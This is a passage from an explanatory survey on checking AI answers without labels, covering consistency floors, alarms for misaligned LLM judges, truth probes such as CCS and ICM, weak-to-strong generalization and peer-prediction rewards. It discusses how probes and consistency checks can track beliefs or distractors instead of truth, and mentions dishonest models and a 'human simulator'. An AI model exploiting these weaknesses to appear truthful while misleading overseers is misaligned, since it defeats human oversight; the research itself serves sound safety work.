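If both systems accept both claims in a contradictory pair, they must have accepted the same false claim, whichever of the two it is. The share of pairs where this happens is the consistency floor. False agreement can't be lower than this floor, however strongly the systems' errors are correlated.

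In an example from the paper, two systems judge 100 pairs. Both accept the false claim on 10 pairs, and on 6 of those both also accept the true claim. False agreement is therefore 10%, but the floor is only 6%, because the other four shared errors involve flips. Without labels, those four look like pairs on which the systems agree on the truth.

False agreement also has an upper limit, but it is hardly useful. Suppose the two systems accept some claim in common on 90 of the 100 pairs. In 6 of these they accept both claims, and in the other 84 the single claim they share could be true or false. False agreement could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 90%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that these limits are the tightest possible without labels or further assumptions. Assuming independent errors gives a lower upper limit, but false agreement often exceeds it. When they used Dawid and Skene's algorithm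 to estimate this limit for pairs of models judging film reviews, the actual false agreement was above it for 51 of the 78 model pairs.

### What fifteen models showed

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and the largest had 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, inference from short texts, and the sentiment of film reviews.

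They measured whether each model treated a claim as true in two ways. The first was the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The second was a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled claims to tell from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The models answered "Yes" far too often, and this alone produces shared errors. The comparison below therefore adjusts each model's outputs to accept the same share of claims as its probe. The first four rows are averages over all the datasets. The last two give the range for typical pairs of models on reading comprehension, inference and film reviews.

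| | Text outputs | Internal probes |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that both accept | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Jointly accepted claims that are false | 8–37% | 5–22% |
| Minimum certified by the floor | 2–11% | 0.5–5% |

On one dataset, then, more than a third of what two models agreed on was false. On simple facts the figure was below 3%.

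The probes shared fewer errors than the outputs because each probe was more accurate. Their errors were no less correlated than those of the outputs. The comparison also favours the probes, since they were trained on labels and the outputs were not.

The formula shows why mixing model families helped so little, even though it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For two systems that each accept 20% of false claims, that cut would lower false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.2%, because the part due to individual error rates stays the same. The measured change was smaller still. False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one kind of probe, and 8.4% within and 8.9% across with another. Pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

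The floor can show that shared errors exist, but most of them still have to be found. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank jointly accepted claims by how likely they were to be false. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only about 65% of the time on new ones, where chance is 50%. A simpler method is to review the claims for which the lower of the two probes' confidence scores is smallest. This needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. When a tenth of the claims were reviewed this way, 23% of those reviewed were false, compared with 10% under random review. The method helps decide which claims to check when expert time is scarce, but it will miss any error that both probes make with high confidence.

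### Why training for consistency empties the test

The floor counts only contradictions, so a system that always accepts exactly one claim of each pair has a floor of zero, whatever its error rate. Anyone can build such a system by having a model score both claims and accepting the one with the higher score, but it may still accept the false claim every time.

The same effect is milder in the probes. When Gorbett and colleagues trained one kind of probe on a single claim from each pair, the floor certified between 59% and 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. Training on both claims pushes a probe towards consistent answers, and the floor then certified only 37% to 48%. With the other kind of probe, trained on both claims of reading-comprehension pairs, the floor certified 5% of false agreement, and in 73% of cases both probes had flipped the pair.

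A low floor can mean that two systems share few errors, or that training has removed their contradictions but not their errors, and we can't tell which from the verdicts. This is a serious limitation for advanced AI, because developers have good reasons to train out contradictions, and some methods use consistency as the training objective.

The guarantee also requires that the two claims in a pair cannot both be true. If both are true, a system that accepts both has made no mistake. A proper complement is easy to write for a comparison of two unequal numbers, but harder for a claim such as "this design is safe", because people may disagree about what counts as its opposite.

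### When judges cannot all be good enough

Disagreement between judges is also a kind of contradiction, since two opposite verdicts on the same answer can't both be right. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) use such disagreements in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* to test whether a group of judges could all meet a required standard.

In the NTQR demonstration, Claude Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 281 arithmetic answers. To meet the standard, a judge had to be right on more than half of the faulty answers and more than half of the correct ones. Mistral flagged only 27 answers as faulty, so it could have met the standard only if fewer than 54 were faulty. GPT-4 flagged 234 and passed the other 47, so it could have met the standard only if fewer than 94 were correct, which means more than 187 were faulty. No answer key satisfies both conditions,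 so at least one of the two judges fell short.

The same reasoning works for any required accuracy t on each kind of answer, correct or faulty. Let θ be the share of answers that are faulty. A judge that meets the standard must flag at least t of the faulty answers, so it flags at least tθ of all answers. It must also pass at least t of the correct ones, so it flags at most 1 − t(1 − θ) of all answers. These limits are 1 − t apart whatever θ is, so two judges whose flag rates differ by more than 1 − t can't both meet the standard. Mistral flagged 10% of the answers and GPT-4 flagged 83%, a gap of 74 percentage points, so they can't both be at least 27% accurate on both kinds, whatever the answer key.

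In many cases, the alarm does not go off even though a judge is bad. The answer key for this test shows that Mistral caught only 11% of the faulty answers and GPT-4 passed only 48% of the correct ones, but comparing either of them with Claude, which met the standard, set off no alarm. Claude's and Mistral's verdicts would fit an answer key with 40 faulty answers, by which both judges would have met the standard, but the real key had 237. Even a rough idea of that number would have helped, since anyone who knew that at least 54 answers were faulty could have identified Mistral as a failing judge from its own total.

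Comparing verdicts answer by answer makes the alarm more sensitive than comparing totals. Two judges might each flag half of the answers but never the same ones. Their totals are identical, but exactly one of them is right on each faulty answer, so at most one of them can be right on more than half of the faulty answers.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the method to judges with more than two possible verdicts, such as "A is better", "B is better" and "tie". The procedure goes through every possible count of true labels, works out which accuracies would fit the judges' verdicts, and sounds an alarm if no count lets every judge meet the standard. It allows for correlated errors because it considers every pattern of errors that fits the verdicts. However, judges who agree never set off the alarm, even if they are all wrong.

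The alarm proves that no answer key would let all the judges meet the standard. Usually this means that a judge is bad, but the questions may also have no single right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests applying the method to human experts too. When researchers build an answer key from the votes of experts who disagree, they could report the highest accuracy the experts could all have had, which is more informative than an agreement rate of 80%.

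### Agreeing witnesses

Contradiction proves error, but philosophers have debated whether agreement is even evidence of truth. The debate concerns coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. One old objection is that two equally coherent sets of beliefs can contradict each other, just as a system can flip every pair of claims and remain consistent.

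The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* recounts an influential 1946 argument by C. I. Lewis. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each could have told any of a huge number of false stories, so they would rarely all tell the same story unless it was true.

Agreement between independent witnesses can greatly raise the chance that they are right. Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 10% of the time and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. A suspect named by one witness has a 10% chance of being guilty. That rises to 55% if two witnesses independently name the same suspect, and to 93% if three do. The increase is much smaller on yes-or-no questions, because witnesses who are wrong all give the same answer. If both answers are equally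 likely beforehand, two independent witnesses who are each right 60% of the time are right in 69% of the cases where they agree.

Lewis thought that each witness needed at least a little credibility for this to work. The philosopher Laurence BonJour denied it, and argued in 1985 that independent agreement could create credibility from nothing. Erik Olsson showed in 2002 that Lewis was right, given two conditions. One is conditional independence. The other is that neither report, on its own, changes the probability of what it reports. If A is the statement and E₁ and E₂ are the two reports, conditional independence gives

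odds of A after both reports = odds of A before × P(E₁ | A)/P(E₁ | not A) × P(E₂ | A)/P(E₂ | not A)

A report that leaves the probability of A unchanged is equally likely whether A is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 any number of times doesn't change them. If each report raises the probability a little, and the witnesses are conditionally independent, two reports raise it more than one does.

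The result doesn't refute every form of coherentism. Roche points out in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* that coherentists can accept that individual reports have some credibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes weaker conditions, proposed by Michael Huemer, under which agreement can raise the probability of a statement even though an uncorroborated report would not. But Huemer showed only that agreement can have this effect under those conditions, not that it must.

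### When a more coherent story is less probable

Witnesses seldom say exactly the same thing. More often they report different facts that fit together, or cohere, to some degree. Bovens and Hartmann (2006) prove in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* that no measure of coherence can guarantee that greater coherence makes the whole story more probable, even under favourable conditions. They assume that each fact comes from a separate source, and that the sources are independent, equally reliable, and more likely to report a fact if it is true than if it is false. They also assume that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the facts, separately and in combination, and that any two sets of facts can be ranked by it.

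The proof compares two sets of three statements. In both sets, the chance that all three are true is 5% before anybody reports them. The sets differ in how the remaining probability is spread:

| | One statement false | Two false | All three false | All true, after reports from good sources | All true, after reports from poor sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
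| Second set | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

A good source here is one tenth as likely to report a false statement as a true one, and a poor source is half as likely. With good sources the second set is more probable, and with poor sources the first set is. So if somebody calls the first set more coherent, the more coherent set is less probable when the sources are good. If they call the second set more coherent, the same thing happens when the sources are poor. The formula behind the last two columns is

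P(all true after the reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

where aᵢ is the initial chance that exactly i statements are false, and x is 0.1 for the good sources and 0.5 for the poor ones. Good sources almost eliminate the cases with two or three false statements, so the result depends mainly on a₁. Poor sources leave those cases in play.

For sets of two statements, the problem disappears if both sets are equally probable at the start, but it remains for sets of three or more. Bovens and Hartmann suspect that their weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence, so they would rather give up a complete ranking than the idea that coherence matters. Their result therefore still allows coherence to count as evidence in particular cases, provided we know how reliable the sources are.

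A single AI model falls outside these favourable conditions. Even if a hundred of its answers fit together perfectly, they all come from one source, and the same training may lie behind all of them. Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency checks could still expose dishonest models, much as long questioning can expose a liar who has to keep an invented story straight. This assumes that the truth is easier to tell consistently than a falsehood. A human simulator, which answers as its overseers would, doesn't need to invent a story, so its answers will be about as consistent as the overseers' own beliefs.

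## Assuming that truth is the easiest pattern for a model to find

A set of answers can be consistent and still wrong, so consistency alone can't identify the true set. Several methods therefore also assume that, of the many patterns that may satisfy the rules of consistency, the truth is the one a language model finds most easily. The reasoning is that a model learns by predicting a lot of text, and information about what is true helps with many of those predictions. Truth should then be prominent, or "salient", in what the model has learned, and a search with a few simple constraints might find it without any labels.

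### Searching the activations

Burns and three co-authors built the best-known method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). As Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, explain, it ignores the model's answers and reads its activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes a text. Each question appears in two versions, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The method records the activations for both. It then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No", so that the final word no longer tells them apart. Finally it trains a probe that turns activations into a number p between 0 and 1, to minimise the average over all questions of

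[p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + min{p(Yes), p(No)}²

The left-hand term measures consistency. It is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the right-hand term penalises a lack of confidence, which gives that probe a loss of 0.25.

Neither term in the loss refers to truth. A probe that gives 0.9 to the "Yes" version and 0.1 to the "No" version has a loss of 0.01, and so does a probe that gives 0.1 and 0.9. The loss therefore doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", just as the three-judge formula didn't determine whether the judges were good or bad. In their experiments, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires an answer key. They also suggest a method that doesn't need one. If the probe puts two statements at opposite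 ends of the scale, the claim that both are true must be false, so the end where the probe puts that claim means "false". This could distinguish truth from its opposite, but not from the beliefs of some consistent person, who would also reject the combined claim.

Across ten datasets and five older models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly and correcting for their bias toward certain answers gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. In another test, a prefix full of absurd answers lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly to 83.8%. A prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the odd format rather than from the model imitating the falsehoods. Burns and colleagues hoped that such probes could detect lies, but had no lying models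 to test them on.

Truth also seemed easy to find. A single unlabelled question was sometimes enough to train a good probe. Principal component analysis (PCA), which here finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, reached 70.1% accuracy without the consistency loss. This supports the idea that truth was prominent in those models on those questions, but it also suggests that the accuracy came mostly from that prominence and very little from logical consistency.

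### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the consistency rule fits any yes-or-no property whatever. Let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the others, and take a probe with p(Yes) = h and p(No) = 1 − h. Then

consistency term = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence term = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

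The probe has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, yet it has nothing to do with the answers. A companion theorem, which uses a version of the loss with a small asymmetry removed, shows that any probe can be converted into another with the same loss and any chosen set of answers.

The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that they can be as simple as the probe in CCS. Which probe training finds depends on what is prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, read film reviews, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the accuracy of every unsupervised method fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to identify the added word, some with 100% accuracy.

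The next experiment used opinions, which, unlike the bananas, appear in many real datasets. Each prompt included a randomly chosen view attributed to a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her view instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than a representation of Alice's beliefs.

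A subtler version avoids that problem. The model saw examples in which Alice named the topic of a text correctly unless it was about a company, when she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. The probes then judged a new text whose topic she hadn't yet named. When the text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values, and they performed well on other topics. Someone with answer keys only for those other topics would have had no reason to reject them. PCA and a clustering method were less affected in this case.

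In all of these experiments, probes trained on labels still found truth in the activations, but it was less prominent than something else. Training a model to follow instructions helped somewhat. With one such model, the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the unsupervised probes reliably tracked it. In a post about the work, Farquhar and colleagues were over 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to help directly with alignment, and about 70% confident of the same for the wider class of methods based on consistency.

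*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS, once it has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. The paper's remedy is to group similar examples and normalise each group separately, but this gave no appreciable improvement in a later test with a distracting opinion in the prompt.

### Labels that predict one another

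A more recent method works with the model's predictions instead of its activations. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, labels a whole batch of claims as true or false and gives the batch a single score:

score = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, P is the probability that the pretrained model gives that label after reading the other labeled claims, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is called mutual predictability. It is high when the labels all follow one concept that the model has learned, because each label is then easy to guess from the rest. The count of contradictions prevents trivial solutions such as labeling every claim true.

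Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether hacking a program's tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, so there are four possible labellings. Two of these mix good and bad behaviour and are hard to predict. The other two are equally consistent, but in one, honesty and correct code count as harmless, and in the other, lying and hacking do. The model gives the sensible labelling a higher probability because it has learned how people use the word "harmless". So ICM, unlike CCS, has a way to choose between a concept and its opposite.

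With thousands of claims there are far too many labellings to try, so the method searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the existing labels.
3. It repairs any contradictions this creates and recalculates the score.
4. It keeps the change if the score has risen. If the score has fallen, it keeps the change only with some probability, which is lower for larger falls and shrinks as the search goes on.

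The search usually takes two to four steps per claim. The researchers then train the model on the labels it has produced. These are the resulting accuracies, with CCS for comparison:

| Task | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
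| Guessing which blogger is male | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

The reference labels are the correct answers, except in the third row, where each label is one human annotator's judgment. The results were so good that Wen and colleagues suspected the labels had leaked, and one of them replicated the findings separately with different code.

They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. But the scores came from another AI model, so they measure that model's preferences rather than how often the assistant was right.

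Two smaller experiments suggest that the answers come from the pretrained model. Starting the search with labels that were all wrong reduced accuracy only moderately. ICM's labels also worked better for prompting a model than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task more closely. If so, the search finds the model's concept, including its mistakes, and is reliable only to the extent that this concept matches the truth.

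A test designed to show ICM's limits used an invented person who likes poems about the sun. In every pair of poems, exactly one contained the word "sun", and that one counted as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. This is unsurprising, since nobody could work out the preference from the instructions. But even when the concept it needs is missing, the search keeps looking for labels that fit together, and one cannot tell from their score that they answer a different question.

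*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when nobody provides supervision, self-improvement methods get it from the pretrained model. These methods look, exactly or approximately, for the set of answers that is jointly most probable according to that model. This is also the set with the shortest description when the model is used to compress it, so the methods apply Occam's razor with the pretrained model in place of the programming language. The paper proves that, when some labels are available, a preference for short descriptions gives the best worst-case guarantee of its type if the model used for compression is the closest available approximation to the process that generates the correct answers. The link between this theorem and purely unsupervised methods is partly a conjecture.

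The condition about approximation requires truth to be prominent. A pretrained model closely approximates what people write, so it also closely approximates the correct answers where people are usually right. On questions that people get wrong, a very coherent set of answers may reproduce their mistake.

### Labels for easy questions, or from a weaker teacher

Some supervision is usually available, and it can rule out the less plausible patterns. In easy-to-hard generalization, a developer trains a model on easy questions with known answers and hopes it will apply the same standard to hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that this often worked as well as training on hard questions. Training on easy questions could even be better, because labels for hard questions cost more and contain more errors.

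Later work is less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels and found that the benefit shrank significantly as the difficulty gap between training and test questions grew. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy planning problems helped with harder ones of the same form, but the benefit was almost zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different representation.

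Easy labels would eliminate the banana probe, which gets half of the easy questions wrong. They don't eliminate the human simulator, which answers as its overseers would, because people get easy questions right. So the method only requires truth to be more prominent than the rivals that agree with it on easy questions. This is a weaker assumption than the one behind CCS, but it doesn't rule out the human simulator, which is the rival that matters most for advanced AI. The experiments can't rule it out either, because they measure hardness by things such as school grade, and somebody knew the answers to the hard questions.

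*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies strong models trained on labels from a weaker model, some of which are wrong. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for an AI more capable than they are. Suppose the weak model labels 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A strong model that has learned the truth will match 800 of the labels, while one that has learned to imitate the weak model will match all 1,000, so the training objective favours imitation. The hope is that the strong model already has a good representation of the truth, and so learns to give true answers before it learns the pattern in the weak model's mistakes.

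The length of training therefore matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that the main limits are the teacher's quality and the student's tendency to overfit the teacher's labels if trained too long. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. Anyone can measure that disagreement without an answer key. But a student that departs from its teacher in the wrong direction can disagree just as much, so the disagreement shows how much the student has improved only if the assumptions hold.

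Another approach uses the weak labels only where they are needed. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model already knows the answer to. The classifier was trained on one set of science questions and generalized to some degree to other subjects and difficulty levels. This approach assumes that "the model knows this" generalizes from easy questions to hard ones, instead of assuming that truth does.

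### Three tests with less convenient data

Most of these successes come from datasets that suit the methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual datasets have no feature more prominent than truth, contain about as many true claims as false ones, and include only questions with a definite answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties.

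They compared several ways of getting true-or-false judgments from two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both far behind current models. Some methods used only prompts. The most elaborate, bootstrapped prompting, has the model label examples over several rounds, each time with its previous labels in the prompt. It is a substitute for ICM that needs less compute and has similar accuracy. Other methods trained probes, using CCS, PCA or easy-to-hard generalization from labelled claims about which of two numbers is larger. Random probes served as a lower baseline, and probes and prompts that used correct labels served as an upper one.

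Methods that assume truth is the easiest pattern to find may lose accuracy when another feature is prominent. In one test, the model had to say which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than 2 with a change of tense, presumably because these features are less prominent.

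The next dataset contained political statements, with nothing artificial added, labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual accuracy. This was still true of every method except ensembles of PCA probes when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. In a set of online comments, when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness.

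**Unbalanced data.** A developer who wants to find rare misbehaviour will have mostly harmless examples, which should be a problem for CCS. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false. Subtracting the average of each group therefore removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". CCS and PCA did much worse when all the mathematical solutions in the training set were correct. They did as well as usual or better when all the solutions were incorrect, even though the same argument applies.

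A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. Canavan and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing would score 50%. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method exceeded 75% except the easy-to-hard probe, which never uses those sequences. It reached 87% with the larger model but only 67% with the smaller one. According to the companion post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), performance was already low with balanced data because of distracting features such as text length.

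**Questions without a definite answer.** The last dataset mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where G stands for the scores on mathematics, P for the scores on politics, Var for how widely the scores spread and μ for their average. The result is 100% if every opinion gets the same score, in the middle of the mathematics scores, and 50% if the two sets of scores look alike. Every method without correct labels for this dataset came in below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics well. CCS had partly learned to tell mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up, as Canavan and colleagues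 report, classifying all the liberal answers as correct.

They also tried two remedies. The first was to combine many probes, in the hope that at least some would track the truth. They added probes to the vote one at a time and reversed a probe's verdicts if it disagreed with the group so far on more than half of the examples. This again relies on the prominence assumption, because it assumes that truth is what most of the probes have in common. The second remedy used the easy labelled questions, either by training one probe on both kinds of data or by giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy questions. Both remedies sometimes helped. The PCA ensembles were not misled by political leaning, but they were still misled by toxicity, and no method was reliable on any of the three challenges.

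These results may even overstate how well the unsupervised probes work, because the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". But they didn't test weak-to-strong methods or methods that retrain the whole model, so those might do better. Their main worry is that nobody would notice such failures. For example, a company might use one of these methods to look for AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss. Without labels to check the results against, it might discover that the method had failed only after a disaster.

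### Whether capability helps

These failures may be temporary if truth becomes more prominent as models improve, and there is some evidence that it does. On common misconceptions, ICM fell moderately short of training on correct labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but roughly matched it with the 70-billion-parameter one. The easy-to-hard probe also found malicious commands much more reliably in the larger model. We would expect this trend because a more capable model predicts more of the world correctly, and it must contain the information needed to do so. Farquhar and colleagues also discuss Burns's suggestion that only a few features in a model will behave like truth. If so, it might be feasible to list them all and identify the correct one.

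Farquhar and colleagues disagree, and argue that more capable models also get better at representing alternatives to the truth. A model that predicts internet text well needs to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth, so stricter consistency rules won't rule them out. Their argument could be extended, because when a writer is mistaken, the writer's belief, rather than the truth, predicts the next sentence. Belief may therefore be more useful than the truth to a model trained on human text.

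The improvements with scale don't show whether a model reports the truth or simulates a well-informed person, because in most of these tests the two give the same answers. Well-informed people wrote the answer key for the test of common misconceptions, so a model that simulated such a person would score just as well as one that reported the truth. The best evidence against simulation comes from the task of identifying bloggers' gender. Human annotators got only 60% right, so a model that predicted their guesses couldn't have reached 80%. But bloggers often reveal their gender, so a model can learn from text what distinguishes men's writing from women's even if no reader has noticed it, whereas text about whether an untried research plan is sound consists mostly of opinions.

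Greater capability will probably make both the truth and human beliefs easier to find, but the assumption requires the truth to be the easier of the two. Many of the models in these experiments had only learned to predict text. Later training on tasks whose outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as making a program run, might make the truth easier to find relative to human beliefs, while training on human approval might do the opposite. To test this, researchers would need questions that most experts get wrong but whose answers are known.

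## Rewards for honest answers and the shared beliefs they need

An overseer who can't find the truth inside a model might instead give the model a reason to report it. This is simple if the truth will come out later. A weather service, for example, can pay its forecasters according to how well their forecasts match the next day's weather. If the truth never comes out, the overseer can only compare an answer with someone else's. Peer prediction rewards an answerer for how much its answer helps predict the answers of others, and under certain assumptions honest answers earn the highest reward.

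### Why paying for agreement fails

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the method for reviewers of things like restaurants and research proposals. In its example, half of all products are good and half are bad. A good product pleases 85% of the people who try it, and a bad one pleases 45%. A reviewer who has a bad experience should conclude that the product is probably bad. But the next person still has a 54% chance of a good experience, so a reviewer paid for agreeing with others would do best to report a good experience instead of the bad one.

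The website can pay for a prediction instead. The reviewer reports only "good" or "bad". From that report, the website works out how likely another reviewer is to say "good" or "bad", and it pays the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the other reviewer actually says. After a "good", it expects another "good" with 71% probability. After a "bad", it expects a "good" with 54% probability. The dissatisfied reviewer can therefore expect

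score for reporting "bad" = 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

score for reporting "good" = 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

Both scores are negative, but the website can add a fixed sum to every payment without changing which is higher. The reviewer expects a higher score from an honest report because it leads the website to the probabilities the reviewer believes, and the expected logarithm is highest when the website uses those probabilities.

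The calculation assumes that the other reviewer is honest too. Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to behave differently. The gain from honesty is also only about 0.06 points, and a friend of the seller may have more to gain from a good review. Miller and colleagues suggest scaling up all the payments until honesty outweighs any such interest. If a good review were worth $100 to a reviewer, the website would have to pay well over $1,000 per point, and it would have to know roughly how strong the interest was.

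### What everyone has to believe

The website and the reviewers must also agree on the three figures in the example (50%, 85% and 45%) before seeing any private evidence. Such shared beliefs are called a common prior. Suppose one reviewer has private reasons to be 90% sure that the product is good. After a bad experience, this reviewer still thinks the next person has a 73% chance of a good one. The website will put that chance at 54% if the reviewer reports "bad" and 71% if the reviewer reports "good". The false report pays better because 71% is closer to the reviewer's own estimate.

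Miller and colleagues would also let reviewers report such beliefs, ideally before they try the product. When the website has enough past ratings, they expect most reviewers to trust its estimates.

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, relaxes the requirement a little. The respondents must still share a prior, but the organiser doesn't need to know it. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how everybody else will answer. The organiser rewards predictions for accuracy and scores each answer by

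ln (share of people who gave the answer / average share that people predicted for it)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted.

This rewards honesty because people treat their own experience as evidence about other people's. In the product example, satisfied reviewers predict that 29% of reviewers will say "bad", and dissatisfied ones predict 46%. A dissatisfied reviewer therefore expects "bad" answers to be more common than reviewers predict on average. If there are many other reviewers and they answer honestly, a dissatisfied reviewer can expect a score of 0.15 for reporting "bad" and −0.19 for reporting "good".

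The reasoning fails for a reviewer who is unusually hard to please and knows it. Their bad experience is weak evidence about other people's, so they may no longer expect "bad" to be more common than predicted.

### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same comparison to choose an answer instead of rewarding one. Suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% of respondents say yes but predict, on average, that 75% will. "No" is the surprisingly popular answer because it gets 35% of the votes, more than the 25% people predicted. It is also correct, since the capital is Harrisburg.

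To see why this might work in general, suppose respondents know that 85% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% would if it weren't. They don't know which is the case, so each predicts a yes share between 65% and 85%. If they give the two possibilities about equal weight on average, their average prediction is about 75%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual share is 65%.

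More generally, let v be the share of people who vote for the correct answer, and w the share who would vote for that answer if it were false. A respondent who thinks the answer is correct with probability p predicts a share of

pv + (1 − p)w

Since people are more likely to find evidence for an answer when it is true, v is larger than w. The prediction is therefore below v unless p is 1. So people underestimate the vote for the correct answer, provided they all know v and w and reason correctly from their evidence.

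The predictions supply information that votes and confidence can't. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can identify the correct answer, even with unlimited respondents who reason perfectly. They illustrate this with a simple model of two questions, the second being whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
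|---|---|---|
| Share who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions differ between the two questions.

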